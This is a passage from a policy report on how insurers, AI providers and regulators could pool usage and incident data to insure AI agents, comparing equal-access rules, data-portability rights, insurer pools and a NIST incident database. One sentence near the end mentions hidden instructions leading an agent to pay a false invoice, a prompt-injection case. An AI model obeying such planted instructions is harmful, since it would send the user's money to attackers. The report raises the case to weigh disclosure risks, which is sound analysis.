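Most supporters of mandatory sharing want it for incidents. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary scheme would persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputation. For usage data, they recommend partnerships, but they don't require a provider to offer the same data to every insurer. Such a partnership could easily become the exclusive deal described above.

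### What a mandate would cost small firms

A reporting duty costs a small firm proportionally more. Suppose each shop has to file a monthly report on its refund agent, which takes three hours of staff time at $60 an hour, or $2,160 a year. That would add less than 2% to the clothes shop's insurance spending but 32% to the furniture shop's. Some small shops might give up their agents, or buy them only from large software firms that handle the paperwork, and the rule would then concentrate the market in a different way.

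Reviewers of a paper by Trout and colleagues raised the problem that reports need enough detail to be useful, but the businesses that deploy agents may struggle to supply it. Trout and colleagues suggest that a dedicated AI reporting system record only general types of failure and leave industry-specific details to each industry's existing reporting systems.

Model hosts could supply much of the routine data instead, since an automated monthly total would cost them little per customer. A regulator could then ask small deployers to report only severe incidents, and survey a random 5% of those deployers each year about ordinary failures. The furniture shop would have to answer about once every 20 years. The survey would show how often such agents fail across the sector, though it wouldn't give an insurer figures for a particular shop.

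### What earlier pools achieved

US car and home insurers have pooled data for decades through statistical agents, private organisations that collect insurance data for state regulators. Each insurer uses standard codes to report its premiums, claims and exposure, which is the amount of risk it covered, such as the number of cars insured for a year. The agent checks the data and combines it with other insurers' data. ISO and similar organisations also use pooled data to calculate the expected cost of claims for each type of customer, and each insurer then adds its own expenses and profit. Because the pooled data includes exposure as well as claims, it can be used to calculate claim rates, which isn't possible with incident databases.

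Competitors that share cost information normally risk breaking antitrust law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from most federal antitrust law where states regulate it, though not from the ban on boycotts. Trout and colleagues conclude that antitrust law doesn't stop US insurers from pooling claims data, and they think competition is the main obstacle to doing so.

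The exemption probably wouldn't protect an exclusive deal with a provider. In 1979 the Supreme Court decided that an insurer's agreements with pharmacies weren't part of the business of insurance, and an agreement to buy data from an AI company looks similar. Insurers could also be accused of a boycott if they jointly refused to cover customers of a provider that wouldn't share data.

Statistical agents would need to change considerably to be useful for AI. They were built for risks that change slowly, and the specialist insurers that sell most standalone AI policies generally don't have to report to them. A shared pool meant to prevent any one company from controlling access to data can also end up controlling that access itself. ISO began as a nonprofit association of insurers and became a for-profit company in 1997, and its parent, Verisk, now sells data and services to much of the industry.

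The Closed Claims Project in anesthesiology is the most encouraging precedent for pooling data to improve safety. After malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded insurers to open their files on claims that had been settled or dropped. Anesthesiologists read the files, used a standard form to record what went wrong, and looked for patterns across insurers. Many of the worst injuries involved patients who weren't getting enough oxygen, a problem that better monitoring could often have detected in time.

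Trout and colleagues report that insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the recommended practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Death and permanent brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 32% by the 1990s.

The project probably deserves only part of the credit. Hospitals were also adopting better monitors, drugs and training, and there was no comparison group. The files don't record how many patients had anesthesia without a claim, so the project couldn't calculate the risk of an operation from its own data. It succeeded by explaining how injuries happened. A similar project could do this for AI agents, but it would have to be much faster, since a malpractice claim can take years to close.

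CyberAcuView, the partnership that major cyber insurers formed in 2021, is closer to what AI insurers might set up. Members contribute data and receive analysis of the combined figures. It shows that competing insurers can agree to pool data on a technical risk. But membership is voluntary, so an insurer that prefers to keep its claims private can stay out.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies would need somebody to run, fund and check it. CSIS has proposed that NIST, the US standards institute, host an incident database. The other arrangements in the table are plausible ones based on similar schemes.

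| Remedy | Run by | Paid for by | Audited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access on published terms | Each provider or model host | Insurers, through fees based on cost | A competition regulator |
| Customer's right to send its data to any insurer | Each provider or model host, at the customer's request | The provider for basic data, the insurer for anything more | A consumer or data regulator |
| Independent pool | A nonprofit or licensed statistical agent | Insurers, in proportion to their premiums | State insurance departments |
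| NIST incident database | NIST | Taxpayers | The Commerce Department's inspector general |

**Equal access** would be the most direct remedy for exclusive deals. A provider that gave one insurer a customer's usage data would have to offer the same data to any other licensed insurer the customer chose, at the same price and just as quickly. If the provider sold insurance, the rule would have to cover its own insurance business too. Tesla's interface comes fairly close because it has published prices and requires the customer's permission, but Tesla can still use data it doesn't offer to rivals. An auditor would therefore have to compare what the provider's own underwriters see with what outsiders can buy. State insurance departments supervise insurers rather than AI companies, so a competition regulator would be better placed to enforce the rule. Equal access wouldn't help with hoarded claims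 data, and a provider could comply by not sharing usage data with any insurer.

**A customer's right to its data** would close that last gap. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products such as cars and industrial machines such a right. The user can tell the company that holds the data to send it to someone else, including an insurer. The company must send data of the same quality as its own, continuously and in real time where relevant and feasible. The user pays nothing, but the recipient may have to pay reasonable compensation. The company can withhold trade secrets in limited circumstances.

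A European driver could use this right to send driving data to a rival of the carmaker's own insurance business. The retailer couldn't use it for the refund agent, because an agent that runs on a cloud company's servers isn't a connected product. The Act covers virtual assistants only where they interact with such a product, as when a driver uses one to control a car. Separate rules help cloud customers take their data with them when they switch providers, and these may cover some AI services. But they are meant for switching rather than for sending an insurer a monthly count, and they exclude data that would reveal the cloud provider's trade secrets.

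A similar right for AI services would have to specify which data it covers, such as conversation counts, model versions and filter settings, and would need to include shops that share a software firm's account. Careful shops would still be more likely to use the right than careless ones, so it would improve competition between insurers but would not give regulators representative data.

**An independent pool** would do the most to stop insurers from hoarding claims data, as long as the largest insurers had to contribute. State insurance departments could make contributions a condition of selling AI cover, as they already do for other types of insurance, though they would have to extend the rule to specialist insurers. To prevent a single operator from controlling access to the data, the departments could license more than one, cap fees and guarantee every insurer access. Providers would still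 need to supply usage counts, since insurers can't report exposure they don't measure.

A pool also misses uninsured losses. This gap is currently large because, according to CSIS, most specialist AI policies don't cover businesses that use another company's model, a group that includes most small firms.

**The NIST database** would collect incident reports whether or not anyone involved had insurance. CSIS proposes a voluntary track and a mandatory track. Companies would use the voluntary track to report routine incidents anonymously, as pilots do to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, in return for confidentiality and some protection from enforcement. The mandatory track would cover severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Congress would set the reporting threshold and deadline, and could protect the reports from lawsuits and public-records requests.

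CSIS calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the other three depend on it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes another of the four, having licensed organisations verify AI systems, sponsored the research. CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to share than cyber incidents, because an attacker can't use a report that a model invented a medical code. That is true of many mistakes, but a report on how hidden instructions made an agent pay a false invoice could be very useful to an attacker.

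The voluntary track may be harder to set up than CSIS suggests. CSIS says it needs no legislation, but NASA's system depends on the aviation regulator's promise to limit penalties. NIST doesn't enforce consumer or safety law, so it can't promise a company protection from the Federal Trade Commission, a state attorney general or a private lawsuit. Other agencies could agree to limit penalties, but only Congress could protect the reports in court.

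CSIS also expects that once enough reports have accumulated, actuaries will estimate how often AI fails, but voluntary reports alone can't provide that rate. The mandatory track would be more complete for the sectors it covers. A shop's refund agent is in neither of those sectors, so its failures would reach the database only if the shop chose to report them.
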